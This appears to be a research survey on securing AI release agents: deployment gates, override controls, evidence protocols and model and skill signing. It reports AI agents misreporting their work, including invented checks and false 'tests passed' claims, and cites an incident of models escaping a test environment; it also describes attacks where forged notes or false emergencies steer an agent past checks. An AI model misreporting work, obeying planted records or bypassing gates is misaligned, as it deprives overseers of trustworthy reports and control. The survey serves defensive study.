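If the agent calls a verification program, no argument can change the program's calculation. But the agent still decides whether to call it, what inputs to give it and what to do with the result. A forged note about a successful check this morning may persuade the agent to skip the call. If the agent takes the expected signer from a README that the attacker wrote, the program will accept the attacker's signature. After a failed check, a message that the log is down and the team has agreed to ignore the error may persuade the agent to deploy the image anyway. Setting the expected signer in a fixed policy file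 prevents the README attack but not the other two.

With a gate, the agent can only request a deployment. The gate applies the shop's policy whatever the agent concludes, much as the trusted code in Proof-of-Execution Memory overrules a model that tries to skip a check. The forged ticket from the billing example could still make the agent send a request, but the gate would refuse it.

The attacker then needs something that the gate accepts, such as an image from a compromised pipeline or a false statement by a trusted signer. Otherwise the attacker has to change the policy or find a route to the servers that bypasses the gate. Such a route is easy to overlook. For example, an agent that also holds a password for the servers can log in and start a container directly.

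### How a deployment gate works

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads them across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes has a built-in place for a gate, called admission control. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control happens after the system identifies the sender of a request and confirms their permissions, but before it stores the request.

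Google's Binary Authorization is a gate for container images that uses this stage. Suppose the shop runs the billing service on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes. Based on the Kubernetes documentation and Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a deployment goes as follows:

1. The agent asks the cluster to run `billing@sha256:a41c...`.
2. Kubernetes identifies the agent's account and confirms that it may deploy.
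3. Admission control begins. Programs that may alter the request run first, then those that may only accept or reject it. A single rejection ends the request.
4. GKE consults Binary Authorization, which looks for a rule specific to this cluster or account. If there is none, it uses the policy's default rule.
5. If the rule requires attestations, Binary Authorization looks them up by the image's digest. It checks each signature with a public key from an attestor, a stored record that normally represents one approved signer.
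6. If every required attestation passes, the container starts. Otherwise GKE blocks it and logs the reason.

The sample policy in Google Cloud's *Configure a multi-project setup* has a single default rule, which blocks and logs any image without an attestation from one named attestor. Trying to deploy an unsigned image then produces an error ending in "No attestations found".

The shop's own policy might read like this:

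```text
For the billing image:
    find the image's digest
    require a build attestation for that digest, signed by the release pipeline
    require a scan attestation for that digest, signed by the security team
    require an approval of that digest, signed by the manager
    if all three pass, run the image by its digest
    if anything is missing, invalid or impossible to check, refuse and log

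For every other image:
    refuse and log
```

Gates differ in how they find the digest. Binary Authorization expects the request to contain it. The open-source gate described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* looks up the tag's digest and ensures that the image it checked is the one that runs. In SUSE's *Signature verifier policies*, the verifier returns the digest it checked, and the policy's author has to write the policy so that the cluster uses that digest.

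### What the gate leaves to others

Binary Authorization checks less than the nine-step procedure. The attestation in Google's tutorial contains the image's registry path, its digest and a fixed label for the type of signature. It has no field for the source repository, the branch, the scan result or the date. Google Cloud says the service verifies the attestation instead of repeating the earlier work, so a false statement with a valid signature will pass.

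Whoever signs must therefore make the other comparisons first. The shop could have a separate program carry out the first eight steps and sign the image only if they all succeed. If the release agent could use that program's key, it could approve its own requests. Version 3.5 of the billing service could still be deployed under the sample policy until somebody deleted its attestation, because the attestation doesn't expire.

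Sigstore's controller can check the signer's identity, the predicate type and the contents, including dates, but it is easy to misconfigure. If a policy names a predicate type but sets no conditions on the contents, the controller only confirms that a validly signed attestation exists, so a signed report of a failed scan would pass. If a policy lists several approved signers, any one of them is enough. To require the pipeline, the security team and the manager, the shop could write three policies, one for each, since an image must satisfy every policy that applies to it.

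The controller rejects images that match no policy, but by default it checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that have opted in. An agent with permission to create a namespace could deploy an unchecked image there, unless an administrator reverses the default.

GKE also fails open, letting images through and logging the event, when Binary Authorization is unreachable or returns an error. Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* justifies this on reliability grounds. GKE checks with Binary Authorization whenever it creates or updates a Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, including when it replaces Pods automatically. If GKE failed closed, a Binary Authorization outage would block the replacements, and the redirected traffic could overload the Pods still running. The whole cluster might go down even if nobody had deployed anything new.

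That is a good reason to let an already admitted image restart, but a weak one for admitting a new image. The shop could add a second check to its deployment pipeline, one that fails closed for new releases, and keep GKE's check behind it.

An entry in the gate's log therefore doesn't prove that an image passed. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists four kinds of event: a blocked deployment, an emergency override, a failure to reach the gate, and a dry run, in which the gate records violations without blocking them. The image runs in the last three. An agent that reads "checked by Binary Authorization" in a summary of that log would need to know which kind of event the entry recorded.

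### Quarantine for AI artifacts

Binary Authorization either admits an image or refuses it. The promotion gate that Tan and colleagues propose for AI models, datasets and packages can allow, quarantine or block an artifact. The gate first checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code when loaded. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files. It can also use results from tools that run the artifact and monitor its behaviour.

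In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and records which claims are missing, what the scan found and what would resolve the problem, such as repackaging the model in a safer format. If the organisation then loads the model in an isolated environment and sees it start unexpected programs or contact outside servers, the gate changes its decision from quarantine to block.

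Quarantine suits the many artifacts that merely lack evidence, but somebody has to work through the queue it creates. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay the gate causes, how often it stops harmless artifacts, and how many quarantine records contain useful instructions. So far they have published only the design.

### Which evidence may count?

A gate can verify every signature and still accept evidence from a source that couldn't know the answer. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, addresses this with the Assurance Spine, a set of rules for deciding when evidence justifies a step such as a deployment. Each source has a profile, outside the agent's control, that lists what its evidence may establish:

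```
TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))
```

Here properties(e) is the set of properties that a piece of evidence e is meant to establish, and Cap(source(e)) is the set that its source's profile allows. Only properties in both sets can count. Suppose the release agent submits a signed note that a manager approved the billing image. The note is meant to establish human authority, but the profile for agent notes doesn't include that, so the sets don't overlap. Under Koch's strict rules, the gate rejects the whole note if it is meant to establish anything outside the profile.

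A claim c passes only if the trusted properties of its successful evidence together cover everything the claim requires:

```
Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), over all passing evidence e for claim c
```

A single contradictory failure also stops the claim, so an attacker can't hide a failed scan behind a successful one. The evidence must match the exact artifact and the exact policy version. The system checks the digest, the policy and the approval again immediately before deployment, which closes the gap that form 5 exploits.

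The paper also grades how independent a reviewer is. A second call to an AI model with a fresh context may reduce bias, but Koch doesn't count it as a separate authority, even with a different prompt or model. A company that uses a second agent to review its release agent's decisions would still lack an independent approval.

Koch's tests show that software can apply these rules to prepared cases. Koch proposes a field study to find out whether the rules would reduce harmful releases in practice, which the tests don't show.

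### AI verdicts behind a gate

*Resource-Optimized and Energy-Aware Agentic AI Framework Anchored on Blockchain* (Syed and Khan, 2026) describes AttestChain, a system that combines a fixed gate with AI judgement. Five AI agents examine the source code, dependencies, pipeline configuration, artifacts and runtime settings. Each signs a verdict of OK, WARN or FAIL and records it on a blockchain ledger that several organisations operate. A program on the ledger allows the release only if every area has a valid verdict, none is FAIL and the risk score stays below a limit.

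On 500 synthetic builds, each with at least one planted flaw, AttestChain detected about 38% more flaws than conventional scanners and took 39% less time. It blocked 23 insecure releases that the scanners would have passed. Because the experiment included no flawless builds, it can't show how often the system would refuse a good release.

Syed and Khan also report zero false attestations, but this means only that every verdict came from a registered agent, not that the verdicts were true. If a false scan report convinces the artifact agent, the agent signs a mistaken OK and the gate accepts it. The signed verdict contains a build identifier and the hash of the agent's report but not the artifact's digest, so the release program couldn't detect if someone swapped the artifact under the same identifier. Putting a gate after an AI judge protects the verdict from later changes but does little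 to protect the judge from deception.

### Urgent fixes and emergency overrides

A strict gate can block a fix for a serious fault. For example, if the scanner is down while attackers are exploiting the billing service, waiting for the scanner's attestation could do more harm than deploying the fix without it.

Google lets developers override its internal deployment gate in an emergency, but they must give a reason. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes this gate, which protects services on Borg, Google's cluster system. The gate logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another check looks for running software that doesn't meet the current policy, including anything deployed through an override.

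GKE has a simpler override called breakglass. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, it works through a label in the Pod's specification, and GKE logs every use. A release agent often writes that specification. If the agent can add the label, it decides whether the gate applies, and an attacker only needs to convince it that there is an emergency.

The shop can prevent this by adding another admission rule that rejects the label when the request comes from the agent's account. The rule should also reject an older annotation that still triggers the override. A person with a separate account can then decide whether the emergency is real.

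An override can also leave a misleading record. If the deployment history shows only that the image went live, a later agent may assume it passed. Under Koch's rules, an exception applies to a particular case for a limited time, and the gate records the result as "waived", never as "pass".

### Missing evidence and false refusals

Most third-party software would fail a policy that requires an attestation from its publisher, since few packages have one. The shop can examine such software itself, copy it into its own registry and sign an attestation for the exact digest. That attestation would show that the shop had accepted the software, but not how the publisher built it. Google recommends keeping a repository of third-party code and vetting it regularly, though it says it often can't apply its review standards to every outside change.

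Exemptions take less work but may admit more images than people intend. Sigstore's controller can admit every image from a chosen registry path without checking signatures, and Binary Authorization can exempt images by path, tag or digest. A path exemption also admits anything an attacker later uploads there. Exempting only the digest of the reviewed version avoids this.

A deployment gate also can't check every package inside an image. If the pipeline installed a malicious version of axios while building the billing service, the finished image could still have all three attestations. The shop needs to check dependencies separately when its pipeline downloads them.

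A gate will sometimes block good releases too. On Google's community forum, the user rorynickolls expected Binary Authorization to look up the digest behind a tag, but learned that the request had to name the digest directly. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that a gate that fails closed can reject compliant requests during an outage. Nobody appears to have published how often working gates refuse good releases, so a company has to measure this on its own deployments.

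A dry run is a safe way to do that. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google began this way, but its operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually watches only briefly before it starts blocking. Lees and Chuvakin suggest that other companies first require proof that the trusted build system produced the image, then add scans and approvals. Each additional signer makes it harder for one compromised tool to get an image through, but it can also cause false refusals.

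### Who may change the policy?

An attacker who can edit the policy doesn't need to forge evidence, and neither does an agent that a false record has persuaded to "repair" the gate.

Google recommends keeping the cluster and policy in one project, the attestors in a second, and the attestations in a third, where a project is an area with its own permissions. Only security staff should be able to change the attestors. The policy is still in the project where the release agent works, so the agent's account should be able to deploy but not administer the project. Kubernetes likewise advises limiting who can change an admission program's settings and the namespace it runs in.

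On Borg, a policy change is a code change, and another engineer has to review it. An AI would be a poor choice as the only reviewer, since it may give in to a revised argument. Koch adds the useful restriction that nobody may weaken the rules for a release once its verification has begun. This prevents a team from turning a failure into a pass, though it can still change the rules for later releases.

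Central control may slow teams that need a new signer or an unusual check. Lees and Chuvakin suggest that a central team own the main policy while development teams manage attestors for their own additional checks. A billing team, for example, could then add a payment test but not remove the security scan.

### What is left for the agent?

The agent can still choose which release to propose, gather the attestations and, if the gate refuses an image, find out why. If the scan attestation for `a41c...` is missing, the agent can check whether a different digest was scanned and ask the security team to scan the right one. If the image in the registry differs from the one in the build record, the agent can ask for a rebuild and alert someone that the image may have been swapped. Its report should name the digest and the missing evidence, since a vague phrase like "verification pending" could mislead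 the next reader.

The agent may start a scan, but the scanner should sign the result with a key the agent can't use. The agent can also prepare a quarantined artifact for review, while a person or a fixed rule decides whether to release it.

The agent's judgement is most useful when an image satisfies all the fixed rules. The malicious image `d70e...` passes every check, but an agent that compares it with the previous version might notice that it contacts a new server. The agent should be able to pause the deployment and ask a person to review the image, even though it can't approve an image the gate has refused.

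If the agent can pause a deployment, an attacker could use false warnings to delay an urgent fix, especially by altering the records the agent consults. A person should therefore be able to lift the pause, but the gate should still check the image before it runs.

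## Can an agent prove which checks it ran?

In the online shop, the scanner signs its own results with a key the release agent can't use. Much of what agents tell each other isn't signed this way. One agent writes "the tests passed" or "I scanned the image", and another agent acts on it. The first agent may be mistaken or may have invented the check, or an attacker may have planted the claim in something that agent read.

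### How often do agents misreport their work?

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session logs. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported.

Most of these problems probably didn't concern checks. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6% misreported the outcome of a check. In one of those cases, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary line, which gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". A later run found an error. Another agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version.

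The same mix-up of versions appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents. Six reports on newly built agents contradicted the record. Four said the code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had tried.

Newer models do better on tests designed to provoke false reports. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by reporting actions or checks it hadn't performed. Sol also failed ten times as often to admit that a search tool it needed was unavailable. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older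 Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's rates, at least, don't apply to everyday work, because the company chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty.

On ordinary tasks, agents may well run the checks they should. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. Even so, Codex CLI once reported that it had implemented two functions and, in the same message, that its tests had failed.

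An agent can also give a false report because it was instructed to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when its operator instructed it to.

A second AI model may not detect an invented check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro invented a robustness check, including counts of the items examined. An AI grader that never compared the report with the code gave it full marks. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads the log, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. The same model caught 60% when it was simply asked to look for such claims.

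### Who writes the record?

This kind of detector can't be more reliable than the log it reads. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

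An agent's report that it ran a check becomes evidence when somebody else records the event and the agent can't change the record. Giving the agent a signing key isn't enough, because a misled agent will sign the false claim. Proof-of-Execution Memory kept such a record for a single agent, but its log relied on a secret key, so outsiders couldn't check it.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a protocol for messages between agents in which each claim can carry evidence that the receiver checks for itself. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) work as follows:

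1. The agent asks to use a tool, such as a test runner. The request goes to an attesting signer, a service outside the agent's control that holds all the signing keys. The signer decides whether to allow the call and records its decision in an append-only log.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, which logs it as attested. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer logs the result as the agent's own report.
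3. The agent writes its message, lists its claims and attaches the log records that support them. Each record comes with a proof that the log contains it.
4. The signer confirms that the agent is writing under its own name, adds the time and a single-use number, and signs the whole message. It doesn't judge whether the claims are true.
5. The receiver checks the message offline, using public keys it chose in advance. It verifies the signature, confirms that the message is meant for it and isn't a repeat, and then examines the evidence for each claim.

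Each claim gets one of three results. A claim is **proven** if an attested record establishes exactly what the agent claims. It is **unproven** if there is no evidence beyond the agent's own report, or if the record shows less than the claim, such as an attempted connection when the agent claimed a successful one. It is **failed** if it is malformed, its evidence doesn't verify, or the records don't support it. One failed claim is enough to reject the message. The receiver can still accept a message with an unproven claim, but should treat that claim as only the sender's word.

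The first version of PCM covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a certain server, and that it wrote a file with certain contents. A test command can hide a failure by including a second command that always succeeds, so PCM accepts only a single plain command that starts with one of 42 listed test runners. An agent can also give a harmless action a misleading name and get a person to approve it. PCM therefore requires three linked records for an approval, which show both what the person was asked to approve and how they answered.

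Proof that an agent ran a test command reveals little about the quality of the tests. Some test runners report success even when their options select no tests, so the receiver has to decide which commands are adequate.

### Testing PCM with false claims

Ghosh built 926 messages from real test runs, downloads, file writes and approvals, and 712 of them were false in some way. For comparison, Ghosh built models of other protocols from their specifications.

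| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the plain Agent2Agent protocol | 712 |
| Only the signature on the message | 643 |
| Receipts from a transparency log | 550 |
| Signed payment authorisations | 504 |
| Log receipts, payment authorisations and signed web requests together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and accepted another 76 with a warning that something was unproven. A receiver that ignored the warning would have acted on 86 false messages instead of 10. As intended, PCM marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven.

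The ten messages that PCM accepted outright all used stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the same tests had then failed. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file it had written twice. PCM accepted every message of this kind in the test, so an attacker who knows this would choose stale evidence. The overall rate of 1.4% is low because the test contained only ten such messages.

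A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing evidence older than a set limit, or older than the last change to whatever it is about to use. If it has the file, it can compare digests. Ghosh has also designed a version in which the executor records which source code the tests ran on.

PCM missed two targets that Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no false messages. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, and it proved 76 of 78. For the other two claims, the agent had reached a server that returned "not found", which the executor recorded as a failure.

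Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the false messages, and fixed three flaws that an earlier run had exposed. The results are good evidence that PCM handles the known kinds of lie, but attackers outside the project may find others. PCM also depends on the signer's key staying secret, because anyone who obtains it can forge messages, approvals and log records.

### A scan result as a sentence and as a record

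Suppose the release agent asks a second agent, which controls the production servers, to deploy the billing image. It writes:

> I scanned the billing image and found no problems.

Even if the sentence named the digest `a41c...`, the scanner and the time, the second agent would have only the first agent's claim as evidence.

PCM has no claim type for scans, so the shop would have to define one. A simplified message might contain this:

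```json
{
  "claim": {
    "type": "scan_passed",
    "image": "sha256:a41c..."
  },
  "record": {
    "position_in_log": 4127,
    "time": "2026-12-01T09:48:12Z",
    "reported_by": "scan-executor",
    "attested": true,
    "image": "sha256:a41c...",
    "scanner_rules": "sha256:18be...",
    "result": "PASSED"
  },
  "log_proof": "...",
  "signed_by": "signer.shop.example",
  "signature": "..."
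}
```

The executor has to compute the image's digest from the bytes it gives the scanner. If it copied the digest from the agent's request, the agent could have one image scanned and get a record for another.

The second agent's verification program checks the signature, the log entry, the digest and the scan's age, as in the nine-step procedure. It also confirms that the signer marked the result as attested and that the scanner's rules are on an approved list. Under PCM's three results, the possible cases would look like this:

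| What the release agent sends | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | Unproven |
| A record of a scan that the agent ran and reported itself | Unproven |
| An attested record for the earlier image, `77e0...` | Failed |
| An attested record of a scan that found malware | Failed |
| A genuine record with one character changed | Failed |
| An attested record of a passed scan of `a41c...` | Proven |
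| The same record three weeks later | Proven, but too old for the shop's policy |

The scan attestation that the shop's gate already requires serves much the same purpose, as would a verification summary that covers scans. A gate's decision doesn't need to depend on which agent requested the scan. PCM is more useful for events that produce no attestation of their own, such as a test the agent ran halfway through its work.

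### Evidence from attested hardware

The second agent can rely on the record because the shop runs the signer. If another company ran both the release agent and the signer, the shop would have to trust that company not to forge the log.

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and answers and blocks unsafe ones. A developer may claim to use one without running it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system in which the developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The developer's instructions to the agent stay private.

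When the enclave starts, the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the public program containing the guardrail. For each answer, that program also computes a second hash:

```
d = Hash(x, r)
```

Here x is the user's request and r is the answer. The platform signs the measurement together with d. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, recomputes d, and checks the signature against the platform's certificate. If all three checks pass, the published code produced r in response to x.

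In the researchers' tests, these checks detected all 10 attempts to run a modified guardrail, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered answers. Responses took 25% to 38% longer with the enclave than without it, and the server cost about $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

The researchers warn against treating the result as proof of safety. Their content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test. Since the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise on it until a harmful answer gets through. The measurement doesn't cover the developer's private agent, which could bypass the guardrail if the surrounding program has a flaw. In the experiments, the AI models ran on outside services, so users had to trust those too.

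A scanner could run in an enclave in the same way. The shop could then confirm that a particular scanner had processed `a41c...` and passed it, even if the shop distrusted the company that ran the scan. The shop would still need a scanner that recognises the malware.

### What does a signed work record leave out?

A true record can mislead if others are missing. Suppose the release agent has three scanners examine the image, two find malware, and the agent sends only the record from the third. In PCM the sender chooses which records to disclose, so the agent could prove that the third scanner passed the image without revealing what the other two found.

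Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose agentic process evidence, a signed attestation that links a result, such as a source code change, to complete logs of the agent sessions behind it. The attestation identifies each log by its digest and can list the models, tools and human reviewers involved. A gate checks the signature, the result and the digest of every log. If the logs include all three scans, a reviewer can find the two that failed.

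As with other attestations, a valid signature doesn't show that the record's claims are true. According to Kainan and Hershman, it doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact either. The program that collects the logs records only the sessions that pass through it, so an agent working outside it leaves no log. Somebody can also delete a signed record without invalidating any signature.

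The collector and its key therefore have to be out of the agent's reach, and the gate has to treat a missing record as a failure. The second condition is easy to get wrong on GitHub, which counts a required check as satisfied if its status is reported as skipped. A gate built on GitHub must therefore explicitly fail the check when the record is missing. Kainan and Hershman have published a design, but no results from a working system.

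### When the source data are false

Complete logs can reveal more than a company wants to share. A supplier might be willing to say that its scan found nothing serious but unwilling to list the minor weaknesses. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier show that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway for such proofs. In its main example, one agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without disclosing the amount. The same method could show that the worst weakness in a scan scores no more than 69 out of 100. The supplier's agent first publishes a commitment, which fixes the score v without revealing it:

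```
C = vG + rH
```

G and H are public values, and r is a random number that hides v. Anyone can use C and the limit to compute a commitment to 69 − v. The agent then proves that this hidden difference lies between 0 and a fixed upper bound. If v is 43, the difference is 26 and the proof succeeds. If v is 91, the difference is −22, which lies outside the range, so the agent can't produce a valid proof.

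Creating a proof for 32-bit numbers took 6.2 milliseconds, and checking it took 1 millisecond. The limit comes from a signed list that the agents can't edit, because a compromised agent could otherwise choose its own limit and prove that it had met it.

But the proof covers only the number the agent committed to. If the scanner reported 91 and the agent committed to 43, the proof is valid and the image is still dangerous. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the computation the proofs require.

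The preferred remedy is to create the proof next to the original data, so that the agent never handles the number, and to have the data source sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also combines the proof with an enclave attestation, which shows that a specific program read the value. Tests of this combination have so far used a mock attestation authority instead of real hardware. Even with real hardware, the attestation would not establish that the score was right. If an attacker had already changed 91 to 43 in the scanner's database, both the attestation and the proof would still verify.

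## How are model weights, agent skills and tool servers verified?

The shop can scan its own copy of a supplier's software even if the supplier's proof rests on a false scan score, but it has fewer ways to check an AI model. Suppose the shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. It downloads an openly published model and adds a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task) that explains refunds. It also connects the assistant to an outside tool server that converts currencies.

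The shop can compute digests and check signatures for the model and the skill, as it does for the billing image. But an engineer can't read a model's weights to learn how it will behave, as they could read a program's code to learn what it does. The skill and the tool's description are ordinary text, and the assistant may follow harmful instructions in them.

### Signing a whole model

A published model is usually a folder that contains the weights, configuration files, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes) and often a template that lays out the conversation. A signature on the weights alone can't reveal tampering with the other files, a gap that *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* exploited.

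The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, can cover the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works as follows:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
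4. The verifier recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the key or identity it expects.

For the shop's model, the manifest might list these invented digests:

```text
config.json        3c81...
template.txt       b90e...
tokenizer.json     07fa...
weights-1-of-2     e4d2...
weights-2-of-2     51bb...
```

As with Linux Mint's signed list of checksums, one signature protects every file listed, including the template.

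OMS accepts Sigstore identities, company certificates, self-signed certificates and plain keys. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate or a plain key, so the shop still needs a trust root.

The format also has an optional section for further details, and OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to add items such as training data sources and hardware. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) lets model users decide whose claims about these details to accept.

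### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs models in its Granite family, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that the signer is identified by a particular IBM email address.

Google has tried a different arrangement with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. This makes it harder to publish a model under another company's name, as long as Kaggle controls who may sign for each organisation. But the signature doesn't protect against tampering before the upload.

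Kaggle's prototype and NVIDIA's catalogue both display a "signed" label, which a release agent could easily mistake for proof that its own copy has been checked. Under NVIDIA's instructions for checking a copy, the user downloads the public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both the model and the certificate, so the shop should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it for later checks.

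Checks are rarer when companies put models into service. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that this check "remains manual" even though producers such as NVIDIA now sign their models. The paper examines KServe, a widely used system for running AI models on Kubernetes. KServe normally keeps the model outside the container image, and a helper program downloads the weights when the container starts. The deployment gate has already run by then. It may have verified the program that runs the model, but not the weights, so an attacker who has replaced them in storage doesn't have to get past it.

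Kliukovkin proposes that the helper program itself check the model against an expected digest or verify its signature, and refuse to start the model if the check fails. Hashing the model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026.

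A company can also package the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can fetch by digest. KServe has adopted a way to do this, which can also make startup faster. Once a machine held a copy of a 140-gigabyte model, another instance started in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when the model had to be downloaded from storage. The first download took up to twice as long as an ordinary one. Existing gates still need custom configuration to check these images.

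### Why can't an outsider rebuild the model?

The shop can catch some compromised pipelines by having a second builder reproduce the billing image. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that this defence fails for trained models because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

Part of the cause is that computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can change the answer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, but (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1 in the first step. The graphics processors that train models carry out many additions at once, in an order that varies from run to run. Each difference is tiny, but later steps build on it, and training can take millions of steps. Different software versions and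 hardware drivers add further variation.

Training the same model twice normally produces different weights even if nobody has interfered, so a mismatch is not by itself a reason to stop a deployment, as it was for the billing image. Few organisations could afford to train a large model twice anyway.

An attacker who takes over a training cluster can therefore produce a model with a hidden harmful behaviour and a valid attestation of how it was trained. This is form 6, except that an independent rebuild isn't available as a remedy. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that, for trained models, SLSA and in-toto move trust from the artifact to whoever signs the attestation without closing the gap.

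### Checking the repeatable steps separately

Training is only one step in producing a model, and Cesarano and Monperrus propose verifying the others in the ordinary way. They call this compositional verification. For the shop's model, it might look like this:

| Step | Can an outsider repeat it exactly? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the training data | Yes, with the same data and settings | Matching digests |
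| Train the model | Usually not | A signed record of the procedure |
| Save the weights in a standard format | Yes | Matching digests |
| Compress the weights | Yes, with the same settings | Matching digests |

An attacker who tampers with any step except training then risks discovery by anyone who repeats that step. Specially protected hardware could make the training record harder to falsify, and researchers could test whether a second training run falls within the expected range of results. According to the paper, neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. The paper also doesn't test compositional verification on a real model.

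The last row of the table has been tested in practice. Many people run models that have been quantized, which means compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits. The person who does this is often not the model's developer, whose signature covers the original weights but not the compressed file. A signature from the person who compressed the file doesn't show that it is safe, because a dishonest person could insert a harmful behaviour and sign the result.

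Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on the model hub Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression, partly because the file format, GGUF, has no field for the build environment.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common format. They supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five on another. Quantization is therefore often repeatable, but publishers would have to record more than they do now.

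As with rebuilding ordinary software, repeating the compression can't expose a problem in the original, here the uncompressed weights.

A model may also derive from several others. Developers can average the weights of two models, or train a small model to imitate a large one. SLSA provenance can list several inputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the problem when they say that in-toto and SLSA can't represent such histories. Their objection is stronger for decisions made along the way, such as the safety threshold that determined which version a company released.

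### What does a verified skill prove?

People can examine a skill by reading its instructions, without repeating any training. NVIDIA signs its skills in the OMS format, and the signature covers the whole folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the instructions may send the agent to a script or a reference document, which an attacker could change without touching the main file.

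NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" if the company has catalogued, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented it. According to its documentation, the scan checks for risky behaviour, the evaluation measures whether the skill helps, and the signature shows that users received the version NVIDIA reviewed. If another publisher calls a skill "verified", an agent that reads only that word can't tell which of these steps the publisher has taken.

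A good evaluation result is not evidence that a skill is safe. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner on 232 skills from a public test collection, and the scanner advised against installing eight of them. Six of the eight belonged to tasks on which skills improved the agent's results. Language models reviewed the eight and agreed on only one real concern, a security testing skill that instructed the agent to guess passwords, collect private keys and give itself lasting access to a machine. Its task required none of these actions. The other seven warnings were probably false alarms, though no human reviewer confirmed this.

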